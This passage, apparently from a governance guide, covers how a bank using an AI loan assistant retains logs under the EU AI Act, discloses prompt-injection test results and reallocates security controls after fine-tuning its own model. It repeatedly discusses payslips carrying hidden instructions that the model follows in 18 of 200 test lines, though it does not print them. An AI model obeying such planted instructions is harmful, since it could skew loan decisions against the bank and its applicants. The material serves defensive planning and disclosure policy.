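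Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise (reproduced by DATUREX, 2024, a data protection consultancy). Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law requires. The logs record events, so the bank doesn't need a full copy of every application to comply.

The bank can settle the rest by keeping three kinds of record:

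1. An event log, for six months. It contains the time, the application number, the model version, the tools the assistant called, the score, a hash of each document and any text that the filter flagged. Tokens (random codes) replace names and account numbers.
2. A content log, for 30 days. It contains the full text, encrypted, and two people must approve any access. It never holds much more than 2,000 applications.
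3. An incident file. When the defender opens an investigation, the affected applications go into a separate store until the case closes.

The payslips are already in the bank's loan files. If someone discovers an attack after four months, an investigator can fetch the payslip from there and use the hash to check whether it is the one the assistant read. After 30 days, the bank loses only the exact text that the assistant put together from several documents. That loss is real, but small compared with the risk of keeping everything.

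The event log still contains personal data, because the bank can turn the tokens back into names. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends strict access controls for the table that links tokens to names, and regularly feeding invented sensitive data into the system to check whether it reaches the logs. The bank could submit an application from a fictitious person once a month and search the event log for the name.

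An agent's intermediate reasoning and tool-call history are easy to forget, but CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) points out that they may also count as records under data law. The framework makes the governance team responsible for deciding whether retention schedules apply to these records, and the platform provider responsible for supplying the retention settings. The bank therefore needs a deletion period for both its own copies and the model company's.

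### Second conflict: disclosing weaknesses and keeping them secret

The model company now knows which 18 of 200 hidden lines its model follows. The bank needs this information to adjust its filter, and the official needs it to judge the bank's tests. CoSAI expects model providers to publish and maintain vulnerability disclosures. But if the company publishes the 18 lines, any applicant to this bank or to another of the company's customers can immediately copy one into a payslip. The tests may also reveal how the company trains its models.

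The way out is to give different people different amounts of detail:

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The type of weakness and the overall rate, 9 per cent | With the next edition of the model's documentation |
| Customers, under a confidentiality clause | The rate for each type of document, and what to filter | Within five working days |
| The official, through the bank | The full report, including the 18 lines | On request |
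| Everyone | The lines themselves | After the new version is in use, or after 90 days at the latest |

The periods are examples of what the two companies could write into their agreement under Article 25(4). The agreement must also allow the bank to give the report to the official, who may otherwise ask for a document that the bank has promised not to share. The AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets. If the company is still concerned, the official could read the 18 lines at its offices without taking a copy.

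The 90-day limit is meant to stop a supplier from calling a weakness confidential for years. Some customers may still be using the old version when the lines become public, so the company should warn them of the date in advance.

### When the bank fine-tunes a model itself

A year later the bank ends the contract. It downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on 60,000 old loan files and runs it on its own servers. The loan officers see the same screen as before, but much of the model company's list now belongs to the bank:

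| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PW.3.1, data checks | Model company | Bank, for the loan files. It can't check the original training data |
| PS.1.3, protection of weights | Model company | Bank, for the fine-tuned weights, which might reveal what the loan files said |
| MDS-01, training pipeline | Model company | Bank, for its fine-tuning systems |
| MDS-04, model documentation | Model company | Bank, for its own version |
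| MDS-07, model hardening | Model company | Bank |
| MDS-08, integrity checks | Both; the bank asked for proof | Bank, which now computes the hashes |
| SEF-08, breach notification | Both | Bank, with no supplier under contract to warn it |

Five entries are new to the bank, and the other two involve more work than before. The bank also gains MDS-12, on assessing the risks of open models, which was not on anyone's list before, so its total rises from seven entries to 13. The controls on scanning files, verifying signatures and using safe file formats also become practical, because the bank now has a model file to apply them to.

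MDS-07 shows most clearly why the entries change. The Cloud Security Alliance exempts customers from hardening the model because they neither train it nor have access to it. Neither reason applies once the bank starts fine-tuning, so if the model obeys hidden instructions in payslips, it is up to the bank to retrain it.

The Alliance's definition of a model provider also mentions distributing models, which the bank doesn't do, but that is no reason to drop the five entries.

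Two other lists give a similar result. The bank's total rises from 17 controls to 24 under Google's list, and from 28 to 35 under CoSAI's Risk Map. Six of the seven added controls are the same in both. This agreement is mild evidence at best, since CoSAI built its list from Google's.

The bank takes on the entries, but its head of security operations shouldn't be responsible for all of them. Data scientists have to check the loan files and harden the model, and IT operations can protect the weights. The defender's new job is mainly to watch the training systems and make sure each new entry has an owner.

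Article 10, on the quality of training data, becomes an obvious addition to the official's list, and the official can now see the training systems because they belong to a company the authority supervises. Replacing the model is probably also a "substantial modification" under the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, unless the bank planned for the replacement in its original assessment. If it is a substantial modification, the bank has to assess the assistant's conformity again before using it.

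### A checklist for judging someone else's mapping

Consultants, suppliers and colleagues will often offer a finished table that links a role to frameworks and controls. These questions help to decide whether to use it:

1. Does it name both the supply-chain role and the job function? A list "for banks" would give the defender and the data scientists the same work.
2. Does it give the edition of every document? The copies of the AI Act by SpringLex and DATUREX have the wording of 2024. The amendments are in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), so anyone who relies on an older copy should compare the two.
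3. Do the linked items cover what the table says they cover? Open three of them and read them. In its guidance on SEF-07, the Cloud Security Alliance refers to AIS-09 for output validation, but AIS-09 is the control on input validation.
4. Does each link come with a relationship and a reason? SEF-08 and Article 73 both concern reporting, but a breach can fall under one and not the other.
5. Can the person named carry out the control? Someone who asks the bank to verify the signature of a rented model hasn't checked whether it has the file.
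6. Does each control have evidence that could turn out badly, such as a test that can fail?
7. Does it list what the author left out, and why? Without that, nobody can tell a decision from an oversight.
8. Does it separate binding law, voluntary guidance and drafts? The defender can postpone a voluntary control, but not a legal deadline.
9. Does it claim a percentage of coverage? Ask what the author counted, since the bank's example gives different totals for subjects and for identifiers.
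10. Does it say which changes would make it out of date? For the bank, the list should include a new model, a new use and any fine-tuning.

A wrong role or a link to the wrong item is a reason to reject the table, because everything based on it will be wrong too. A missing edition or reason is easier to fix, and the author can often do so in an afternoon. An author who can't supply it probably copied the table from someone else.
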